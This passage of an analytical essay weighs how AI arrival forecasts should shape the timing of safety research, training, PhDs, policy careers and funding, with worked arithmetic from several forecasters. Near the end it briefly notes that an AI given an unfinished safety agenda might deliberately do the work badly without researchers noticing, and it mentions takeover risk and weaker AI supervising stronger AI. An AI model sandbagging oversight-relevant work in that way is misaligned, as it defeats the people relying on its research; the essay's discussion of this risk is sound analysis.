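Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of effort would do about three times as much good on the early problem, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

These numbers came from very few people, all at one institute, who had discussed only the first ratio before answering. Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which makes late-arrival work about eight times as valuable as early-arrival work. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, which makes early-arrival work 153 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

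The result also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to the total to the power 0.375, so ten times the effort makes the next unit 2.37 times less valuable, compared with ten times less under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's medians then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 2.37 = 0.78, slightly in favour of late-arrival work. Global health charities are a poor guide to AI safety research, but on these estimates early-arrival work is better only if the power is above about 0.48.

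Nobody knows how much effort the later problem will attract. Suppose the total, r, is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. The average is 50,500, but the formula uses the average of 1/r, so the result is the same as if the total were certain to be about 1,980. The possibility that the field stays small therefore counts for much more than the possibility that it becomes large, and a planner who uses the expected size of the field will undervalue late-arrival work.

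### When work attracts more work

The formula assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this because research on a problem often draws other people to it. He built a second model in which this effect is as strong as possible. In this model, total effort on each problem grows exponentially, and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date.

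Suppose people have put 200 researcher-years into a problem so far, and someone adds two more. Because the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, a 1% increase is worth the same whether AI arrives in ten years or in fifty (0.14 percentage points, if the difficulty has the same range as before). Only the size of the contribution relative to past work matters, so its value is proportional to p/h, where h is the effort up to the present. The comparison becomes

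v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Late-arrival work is now about one and a half times as valuable as early-arrival work.

Cotton-Barratt thought the second model was unrealistic too, because it assumes that effort generates more effort and that this growth never levels off. Both assumptions raise the estimated value of late-arrival work. He expected the truth to lie between the two results. If so, the two kinds of work have similar value, and an unusually good project of either kind will often be better than a typical project of the other. He also took the models as evidence that people preparing for a late arrival should concentrate on recruiting others to the field, since most of the modelled value of their work came from recruitment.

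Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured more early-arrival work, partly because of a guess about what motivates people. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish at the end. He suspected that this put people off more than the appeal of a close and concrete problem attracted them.

### The formulas with current forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's early period ended in 2035. Kokotajlo currently puts roughly 70% on arrival before then, which would make p(S)/p(L) about 2.3 instead of 0.22. But few people now call 2035 early. A cut-off of January 2029 is closer to what most people now mean, and moving the cut-off changes the effort term as well as the probabilities.

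The field's growth gives a rough estimate of the new effort term. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 500 full-time staff in AI policy, governance and advocacy organisations, growing by about 30% a year. Suppose the total effort ever put into safety grows at the same rate, and take January 2028 as a typical early arrival. The total would then be 2.2 times as large by January 2031, 6.3 times by January 2035 and 39 times by January 2042. We can use these as typical dates for Kokotajlo's three later periods, to which he gives probabilities of 35%, 13% and 24%. Averaging 1/r with those probabilities as weights gives an effective ratio r(L)/r(S) of 3.9. This is well below Cotton-Barratt's 10 because about half of the later probability falls in the four years after the cut-off, when the field would be only about twice as large.

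The table uses this 3.9 for each current forecaster and keeps the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance. Results above 1 favour early-arrival work.

| Forecaster | Early arrival | p(S)/p(L) | Direct-work model | Growth model, late work has had 3 times the effort | Growth model, equal effort | Growth model, late work has had a third of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 medians | Within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
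| Kokotajlo | 28% by January 2029 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Greenblatt | About 30% by the end of 2028 | 0.43 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Ord | About 20% within five years | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The direct-work model still favours early arrival on all three forecasts. Ord's figure should probably be higher, because his later dates are further away and leave more time for effort to accumulate.

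In April, Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15% a short time earlier. He described his guesses as unstable. This revision multiplies every result in his row by about 2.4.

In the growth model, the better choice depends on how much effort each kind of work has had so far. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, early-arrival work is better only if late-arrival work has had more than 2.6 times as much effort, and on Ord's the threshold is 4 times. The median answer in 2015 was 3 times, but the balance may have reversed since then. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk professionally already put more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify. One reader replied that researchers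 working on problems other than misalignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if little time remained. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests counting current projects by the arrival date they assume, which would help settle how effort is now divided.

### Replies to the neglectedness argument

A second argument for early-arrival work, which Levin makes in Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, drawing on Greenblatt, is that it is easier to target. If transformative AI arrives soon, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Someone preparing for 2045 has to guess at all of these.

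One reply is that a neglected problem may also be hopeless. Under logarithmic returns, even a little effort has some chance of success. The Global Priorities Project describes an exception, a task with an unknown part and a predictable part, which can't succeed with less than 1,000 units of work because the predictable part alone takes that much. If the field can manage only 600 units before an arrival in 2028, and can't find a shortcut, one more unit aimed at that date doesn't improve the chance of success, however few people are working on the problem. Some tasks also have to happen in sequence. Delaney suggests international agreements as a possible example, where extra people may not make up for missing years.

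Late dates may be neglected too. An answer in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that the public will care most about AI, and safety research will be best staffed, if transformative AI arrives after a moderate wait. A very late arrival would probably follow a slump in AI, during which people might leave the field and dismiss its warnings as false alarms. The totals above don't allow for a slump, because they assume 30% growth every year. If a slump made the field only as large in 2042 as it would otherwise be in 2031, the effective effort ratio under Kokotajlo's probabilities would fall from 3.9 to about 2.5, and the direct-work result from 2.3 to 1.5.

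The argument also treats each person's effort as fixed. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers, as Delaney points out, and will have more influence in ten years. An undergraduate may add very little before 2028, even though each hour of skilled work before then is worth a great deal. She may therefore have more leverage if transformative AI arrives late, while an experienced researcher has more if it arrives early.

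People also disagree about whether to focus on early arrival if it is more dangerous. Delaney gives an argument for each side, and which one applies depends on how dangerous early arrival is. Both arguments assume that effort does most good when success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that some work raises the odds of success by 10%. It raises a 50% chance to 52.4%, a 90% chance to 90.8% and a 10% chance to 10.9%. Someone who thinks the chance of a good outcome is 50% under early arrival and 90% under late arrival should work on early arrival, where the same work does nearly three times as much good. If they instead think the chances are 10% and 50%, they should work on late arrival for the same reason. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive, and that late arrival is safer, can still disagree about which to work on.

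Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early arrival somewhat stronger on balance, and suggests planning around roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, which is early 2029 for Kokotajlo and about 2033 for Ord. Delaney admits that a single date is a simplification, and says people should specialise, with staff at AI companies focusing on earlier dates than high-school students even if both groups assign the same probabilities to each date.

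### What the future is worth if the work succeeds

The arguments so far concern how much one person can reduce the danger. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, adds the question of how good the future would be if people avoided the danger. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world then goes on to do well.

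Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves it first, in a world much like the present one. Most governments and industries have hardly adopted AI, and no binding international agreement covers transformative AI. Better software then drives very fast progress, which could let one company or government dominate the rest. The safety community has plenty of money from its investments in AI companies but not enough time to spend most of it.

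By the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it, especially if China can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and progress after full automation is probably slower. By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had almost twenty more years to learn and save, but they may find the field crowded or the main projects in China, out of their reach.

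The note separates two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the chance that AI takes control from humanity. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. As an illustration, suppose that chance is 80% and the future without a takeover is worth 0.25 on a scale where the best achievable future is 1. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, while raising the value of the future from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

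To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all of that value comes from the chance of a future close to the best possible. They break this chance into four conditions, considering each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The first is that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources. The second is that no war, engineered pandemic or other catastrophe does lasting damage. The third is that enough people start with values that would lead somewhere good if they thought them through. The fourth is that those people don't lock in their views too early or fall for corrupting ideas, and that they reach agreements with people who hold other values.

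| Condition | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Sound reflection and agreement | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
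| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

In her first figure, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage if full automation comes by 2027, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if China gains that advantage. For the United States, the figures are 85% and 22%. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. By 2045, she puts the risk under an American advantage at only 7%, but China's chance of an advantage has risen to 50%, which cancels the gain.

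Taylor and MacAskill both value the future most highly if automation comes by 2035. Its value in the 2035 scenario is 1.29 times its value in the 2027 scenario for Taylor (0.27/0.21) and 1.54 times for MacAskill (0.068/0.044). Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore does as much good as cutting it by 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill's estimates are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, but this makes little difference here because only the ratios matter.

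The published thresholds for 2045 against 2035 are 58% and 93%. Taylor's 93% is too high because her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. The correction lowers her threshold to about 75% and leaves the order of the three dates unchanged.

Forethought's advice differs by type of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on the early scenario. Skilled people will be scarcer than money if little time remains, and Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could beat the 29–54% threshold. Funders should focus on a scenario closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time, because someone has to build organisations and train staff. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of controlled, human-level AI researchers. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year,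 and at that rate eight more years would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6.

People who want to improve the future after humanity avoids a takeover should focus on later dates, such as 2045. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be less likely then, since society would have had longer to prepare and slower progress would let people use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 50% more in 2045. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether the achievable improvement would be larger or smaller by then. Researchers would understand the problems better, but the safety community would probably have lost its close ties to the leading companies. They also note that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which would make an early takeover less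 likely than they assume.

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers. They describe the note as rough, and Taylor calls her estimates for three of the four conditions "illegible guesses". MacAskill was especially unsure about the last condition, which contributes most to the fall in Taylor's estimate between 2035 and 2045. Before doing the calculation, both had expected the future to be more valuable under later arrival dates. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the early scenario first. They care more about the general point that risk reduction should be multiplied by the value of what it saves.

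The thresholds also don't account for how likely each scenario is. Kokotajlo considers arrival before January 2029 about twice as likely as arrival between January 2033 and January 2037. These periods and his threshold for arrival only roughly match the note's scenarios, but a two-to-one ratio outweighs even MacAskill's 54%. On Kokotajlo's timelines, a funder who could reduce takeover risk equally in both scenarios should prepare for the earlier one, despite the note's advice.

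### Weighting decisions by leverage

Levin's Coefficient Giving post, the source of the earlier master's degree example, combines leverage and timing in one distribution. He starts with when people will make the decisions that shape how AI turns out, because many will come well before or after any particular system arrives. Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin largely accepts, estimates that about 15% of these decisions' total importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If humanity survives the first dangerous systems, it will still have to decide what to do with them.

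Levin then multiplies each share by leverage, using a multiplier of 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 for everything later. The shares become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which total 103.3, so 45/103.3 = 44% of the weighted importance falls before 2029. He calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He says they may be completely wrong, but thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. The next table shows what happens if each gap in leverage is half or twice as large.

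| Multipliers | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5, 1 and 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 3, 1 and 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 6, 1 and 1/6 | 64% | 18% | 14% | 5% |

Halving the gaps removes the concentration on early dates. The share for the period before 2029 falls from 44% to 24%, and the period after 2036 then has the largest share.

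The master's degree example shows how much leverage matters for a career. Without leverage, work affects only the decisions made in the same period. The student then gives up 15 points of importance while she studies, before 2029. Afterwards she is 40% more productive until the end of 2036, so she gains 18 points (40% of the 45 in that period), and the degree is slightly better. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the loss rises to 45 points and the job is better. With a multiplier of 1.5, the loss is 22.5 points and the job is still better, though by much less. The break-even multiplier is 1.2.

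Levin's multiplier of 3 is probably too high for some of these decisions. His reasons for it concern worlds where transformative AI arrives early, but Greenblatt's 15% covers every important decision made before 2029, whenever it arrives. A law passed in 2028 counts towards the 15% even if transformative AI arrives in 2040, and by then many more people will have had a chance to amend it.

Levin's reasons also concern how far work can reduce the risks, not how valuable the future that follows would be. Dividing his multiplier by Taylor's 1.29 or MacAskill's 1.54 lowers it to 2.3 or 1.9, and the student should still take the job in either case. If the true multiplier is 1.5, the same adjustment lowers it to 1.16 or 0.97, and she should take the degree instead.

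## Work that takes years to pay off: training, books and new fields

A student who takes a two-year degree gives up two years in which her work might have had an unusually large effect. She also risks transformative AI arriving before the degree has done any good. Every slow project, whether a book, a new organisation or a new field of research, carries this second risk, which is fairly easy to quantify.

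### The chance of being too late

After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book about the biggest risks facing humanity, he thought there was no time for another. In his Forethought essay, he explains why he changed his mind. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and at least another year for it to influence people. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The book therefore has an 80% chance of being in time, so it keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

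The same calculation, which multiplies the payoff by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time the project pays off, works for any project with a single payoff. The next table shows this calculation with Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions. The periods start in spring 2026, and the approximate figures are interpolated between the points in Ord's essay.

| Years until the payoff | Value kept on Ord's forecast | Value kept on Kokotajlo's forecast |
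|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | About 70% |
| 5 | 80% | About 45% |
| 10 | About 59% | About 27% |

Under Ord's forecast, a project that takes five years to pay off has to be 1.25 times as good as one that pays off immediately to be worth choosing. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, it has to be about 2.2 times as good.

Some slow projects are far better than that. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also remembers meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Both of these succeeded, and a fair estimate would also count the organisations and fields that failed. But if even one attempt in a hundred multiplies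 its founder's impact by a thousand, the average multiplier is at least ten, which is enough to outweigh any discount in the table.

### When training is worth the time

Training pays off a little every year, so its value depends on how many working years are left afterwards. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median arrival is M years away, the chance that it has not arrived after d years is 2^(−d/M), which halves every M years.

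A person who starts work now produces one unit of good a year until transformative AI arrives. A person who trains first produces nothing for d years and then m units a year. If transformative AI has not arrived when she finishes, she can expect as many working years ahead of her as she had at the start, because the yearly chance has not changed. Training therefore multiplies her expected total by m × 2^(−d/M), and it breaks even when

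m = 2^(d/M)

To break even, five years of training must multiply a person's yearly output by 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, if the median arrival date of transformative AI is four years away, and by 2^(5/12), or about 1.3, if it is twelve years away. Three months of training must raise yearly output by only about 4% with the nearer median and 1.5% with the later one.

In real forecasts, the chance that transformative AI arrives varies from year to year. If the chance were constant and the median four years away, the probability that it still hadn't arrived after 25 years would be only 1.3%. Kokotajlo's median is also about four years away, but he puts that probability at 10%. The higher chance of a late arrival favours training, because it increases the expected number of working years after the training ends.

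With any distribution, the break-even multiple is a person's expected working years from now on divided by her expected working years after the training. If we count only the next 25 years, Kokotajlo's distribution gives about 8.0 expected working years, of which 4.4 come after the first five, so the multiple is 8.0/4.4 = 1.8.

| Five years of training | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away |
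|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, no retirement | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Constant yearly chance, 25 years of work | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Kokotajlo's and Ord's own distributions, 25 years of work | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The tail makes a large difference under Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly any under Ord's. Retirement matters more under Ord's forecast, because a later arrival date makes someone more likely to retire before transformative AI arrives.

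The formula also assumes that students produce nothing and that all years are equally important. Let w be a student's output during training as a share of what she would have produced in a job, and let L be the value of a year's work during that period compared with a later year. The break-even multiple becomes

m = 1 + L × (1 − w) × (2^(d/M) − 1)

| Five years of training, constant yearly chance | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away |
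|---|---|---|
| No output during training | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Half the normal output | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| No output, early years worth double | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Half the normal output, early years worth double | 2.4 | 1.3 |

If work is worth double while a student trains, and she still does half a normal year's work, the productivity multiple she needs from training returns to its original level. She needs a higher multiple if the gain doesn't last. If AI becomes able to do what she trained for, and her advantage disappears ten years from now, the required multiple rises from 1.3 to 2.3 when the median arrival date for transformative AI is twelve years away.

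Todd, of 80,000 Hours, gave a simpler rule in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so even someone with a five-year horizon should consider it. If the person produces nothing while training, breaking even takes exactly five years of work after the year of training, or six years in all. But if transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the training is worthwhile for anyone whose median arrival date is more than 3.8 years away, because the cases in which AI arrives late add so many productive years.

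The average number of years left is therefore a better guide than the median. Todd mentioned that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had made this kind of estimate to decide whether to get married. Averaging over her timelines, she expected a marriage to last ten years before the world became too strange to plan for. Todd thought ten years might be a little long for planning a career and recommended five to ten. He also warned against assuming that the period ends when AI arrives, because people may still find important things to do ten or fifteen years later if the transition is slow.

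### Which work to do first

The arithmetic so far treats a unit of work as the same whenever someone does it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that some kinds of work are worth much more if done early and others much more if done late. He gave one reason to wait and four to start soon.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, which Cotton-Barratt's relevance term accounts for. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that the AI industry was going to do the same work anyway. Ord notes in a later essay that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote it, so a researcher who spent 2017 preparing for the AI of 2026 would have had to guess what that AI would be like.

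*Course setting* means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if not. It is better done early because people waste more effort the longer they follow a wrong course. *Self-improvement* covers education, better management and anything else that brings a lasting gain and needs little upkeep. For an organisation, it includes reducing the risk of collapse. *Growth* means using work now to obtain more work later, mainly by persuading other people to join. *Serial depth* is the need to do some things in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

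These considerations can greatly change the value of work. Ord found it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much then as later. He recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on growth, course setting and self-improvement, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. Money, political influence and committed supporters were especially worth building up, because people could use them on whatever turned out to matter.

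The advice depended on having decades to work with. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He thought an hour of early movement building could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. Over 25 years, that requires growth of about 20% a year. At that rate, an hour produces only nine hours after twelve years and two after four, and less if the movement runs out of people who are easy to persuade.

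When a movement recruits people who will do their useful work later, each year of waiting adds people but lowers the chance that they will be in time. If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, waiting is worthwhile if the movement grows by more than 6% a year when the median arrival date is twelve years away, and by more than 19% when it is four years away. Few movements grow by 19% a year for long, so on Kokotajlo's timelines recruitment is mainly useful if the new people can contribute soon.

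One reader objected in 2014 that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that attempting research teaches things that planning can't, and that the people expected to do the work later may lose interest before then. Ord had already accepted part of this. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility and keep supporters involved, though he valued it for these effects rather than its results.

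The decade Ord was planning for has ended. When a moderator drew attention to the essay again in January 2026, one reader replied that the community should have put more into growth and less into research, because it still has too few talented and powerful people for the biggest problems. Todd's career suggests a more mixed picture. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled publishing a short call to work on AI in about 2016, but he kept building the effective altruism movement because it suited him and its members could change causes later. Many who followed his advice are now senior people in safety teams, charities and governments, and he almost wishes he had done the same. They worked directly on AI, but they also gained a decade of experience and connections, which Ord would count as self-improvement.

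Ord's reasoning implies that much more of the work should now be direct. The dangers are closer, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, and growth has less time to compound. Todd has drawn this conclusion for himself and moved from movement building to AI over the last few years.

### How often a slow option stays best

As a rule of thumb, Ord guesses in his Forethought essay that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He argues that the best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount.

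Suppose the best option is more than twice as good as the second best for half of people, more than three times as good for a third of people, and so on. Suppose also that the second-best option pays off at once. If someone's best option is a five-year project that keeps 80% of its value, it stays best if it was originally more than 1.25 times as good as the second best, which is true for 80% of people.

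| How often the slow option stays best | Takes 5 years | Takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's forecast | 80% | 59% |
| Ord's forecast, early work worth double | 40% | 29% |
| Kokotajlo's forecast | 45% | 27% |
| Kokotajlo's forecast, early work worth double | 23% | 13% |

Ord's rule would be too pessimistic on his own forecast if it reflected the chance of being too late alone. But he also allows for AI safety being more neglected now than later, and his "half the time" is about right if this makes early work worth 1.4 times as much as later work. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the figure is well below half for most slow projects even without that adjustment.

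The assumed gap between options is invented, and it strongly affects the results. If the gap is smaller, slow options lose more often. If the second-best option is also slow, both lose value and the best one is more likely to stay best. Ord suspects that people working on transformative AI undervalue projects that take five years or more. The table supports him if most of those people reject slow projects almost automatically, since about one person in eight should continue even in the least favourable row.

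### PhDs

A PhD takes about five years, and advisers disagree about how much AI timelines should influence the decision to do one. Some think personal fit matters so much more that timelines hardly count. Others reply that if transformative AI is now expected sooner, fewer people should do PhDs.

Those who emphasise fit rightly point out that a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to more years of school, though the first year or two of an American PhD may consist largely of classes. If a student produces half as much useful research as she would in a job, the break-even multiple is about 1.2 on Ord's distribution and 1.4 on Kokotajlo's. Having a supportive supervisor rather than a neglectful one could easily make a bigger difference than that. Some research careers also require a PhD, so skipping it means choosing a different career rather than starting the same one five years earlier.

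Both sides can be right, because timelines can leave most individuals' choices unchanged and still affect how many people should do a PhD. If the gains from a PhD were spread evenly across 100 people, from nothing to a doubling of output, 77 of them should do one under Ord's distribution and 59 under Kokotajlo's. The right choice is the same for 82 of the 100 under either distribution, but the community should have about a quarter fewer PhD students if Kokotajlo is right than if Ord is.

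The two forecasts disagree more about who should do a PhD if early work has more leverage. If work in the next five years is worth twice as much as later work, 55 of every 100 people should do a PhD under Ord's distribution, but only 17 under Kokotajlo's, so for 38 of them the choice depends on which forecast they believe. A PhD may also be a worse place to work if transformative AI arrives early, because the AI would probably come from systems like today's most advanced ones, which are easier to study inside the companies that build them.

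In his Coefficient Giving post, Levin points out that research meant for a late arrival of transformative AI has to target a distant date, which is difficult, and that a degree at least avoids this problem. Even so, he says he probably won't return to his own master's after a four-year leave of absence. A doctoral student can reduce the targeting problem by choosing a topic that already matters and learning methods that will still be useful if the topic does not last.

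### Career stage and policy

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd bases his advice on three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and much more general AI follows by about 2030. In the second, limits on computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. The more time there is, the better it is to gain skills and try different jobs.

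Todd recommends that most young people prepare for something like the second scenario, because few of them could do much in the first. A new student might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Established people have less to gain from more preparation and can focus on the fastest scenario. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, also stresses in her summary that not everyone has to bet on the earliest dates.

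The best year to aim for is the one in which a person's ability to help, the leverage of work on AI and the chance of being in time have the highest product. Todd instead picks the year in which a curve for the person's rising ability crosses a curve for falling leverage. This can't be quite right, because the curves measure different things and changing the scale of either one would move the crossing point.

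If a graduate expects to be ten times as able after ten years in government, and leverage falls to a third of its present level, a year of her work then would be worth 10 × 0.59 / 3 = 2.0 times a year of her work now on Ord's forecast. On Kokotajlo's, it would be worth 10 × 0.27 / 3 = 0.9 times as much. If she could become 100 times as able, the later date would be the better one to aim for on either forecast. For an experienced official who would improve by only 10%, a year of work then would be worth just 0.2 times a year now on Ord's forecast and 0.1 times on Kokotajlo's, so the next year matters far more.

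Todd's comparison is for a graduate who succeeds, but most people who join a government never reach a really influential position. If one in five becomes ten times as able and the rest only twice as able, they become 3.6 times as able on average. A year of their work in ten years' time is then worth 0.7 of a year now on Ord's forecast and 0.3 on Kokotajlo's. So the case for spending years working towards an influential position depends on evidence that the person is unusually likely to reach one, or on the chance of a hundredfold gain.

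Todd says people often move into policy within a year and sometimes within a couple of months. Some policy questions are so new that nobody has worked on them for long. To be worthwhile, a year of training needs to raise output by 19% if the median forecast for transformative AI is four years away, and by 6% if it is twelve years away, so this kind of move is attractive on almost any forecast. Todd recommends taking a short introductory course, talking to people in the field, and applying for many positions, including fellowships that last between three months and two years. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another job.

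A government job also combines training with output, because an official does some useful work on the way up. It is therefore closer to the half-output row of the earlier table than to a full-time degree. Ord also noted in 2014 that people can use policy influence on whichever problem becomes pressing, so it suffers less from nearsightedness than specialised research does.

### Work left to later AI systems

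In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that research people would need decades to finish may still be worth starting, even if transformative AI is near. An example is *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how systems that pursue goals reason and choose. Once AI can do research, people can give it an unfinished agenda and ask it to continue. If nobody has developed the agenda, they will have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about which ideas to pursue.

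This changes the rule for projects that come too late, because they no longer lose all their value. If P is the chance that people finish in time, and h is the share of the value that survives when AI inherits the work half-done, a project keeps P + (1 − P) × h of its value on average. On Kokotajlo's forecast, an agenda that needs 25 years has only a 10% chance of being finished in time, but if h is 0.5, it keeps 55% of its value. One reader who disagreed with Nesov thought that short timelines make such research less useful by a factor of about ten. If h is 0.1 to match, the agenda keeps 19%, which is still nearly double the 10% it would keep if h were zero. For a five-year project on Ord's forecast, the same h raises the share only from 80% to 82%.

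The size of h depends partly on who controls the AI. One reply to Nesov was that AI companies will decide which research their systems do, so an agenda that their leaders don't respect may never get attention. Researchers should then put more effort into making their agenda credible. Another reader answered that several companies compete closely and sell access to their models, so outsiders could run the research themselves. A third objected that once AI can automate research, companies may keep most of their computing power for their own projects or stop selling their best models. If so, outsiders would need good relations with a company as well as a good agenda.

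It is also unclear whether anyone should trust the AI with this job. Its makers would be asking it to help make AI trustworthy before they had solved that problem. An AI with bad aims could do the work badly on purpose, and researchers who can't judge the results would not notice. Giving the AI a mistaken theory could also do harm if it builds on that theory. So some of the most valuable preparation may be finding ways to check whether an approach works. Todd's remarks about software support this. Engineers who use AI agents say they are busier than before because the agents write more code than the engineers can review.

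Even fast and honest AI researchers may not be enough, because safety work still finishes too late if AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems just as much. An inherited research agenda helps only if it speeds up safety research relative to everything else, for instance by sparing the AI a long search for a promising approach when time is shortest.

The prospect of AI assistance is a reason to postpone some work. One reader of Nesov suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes much less work. Suppose a tool would take one person a year to build now but a tenth of a year if started three years from now, and nobody needs it before transformative AI arrives. Waiting frees about 0.9 of a year for other work, but transformative AI might arrive before the tool is built. The risk is 10% on Ord's forecast and about 30% on Kokotajlo's. Waiting is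 better if a year of other work is worth more than about a ninth of the tool's value on Ord's forecast, or about a third on Kokotajlo's. If the tool would be useful in the meantime, there is less reason to wait.

AI can't shorten every task. Research on ageing depends on following people for many years, so scientists who start collecting data now will give a later AI something it could not produce quickly itself. The same may be true of records of how institutions respond to AI, and of trust between governments, which negotiators can build only through repeated dealings.

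## When to spend money

A donor has much more freedom to wait than a researcher. A donor who does nothing with a million dollars this year still has it next year, along with whatever it has earned, but a researcher can save this year's labour only indirectly, by learning skills, recruiting others or earning money.

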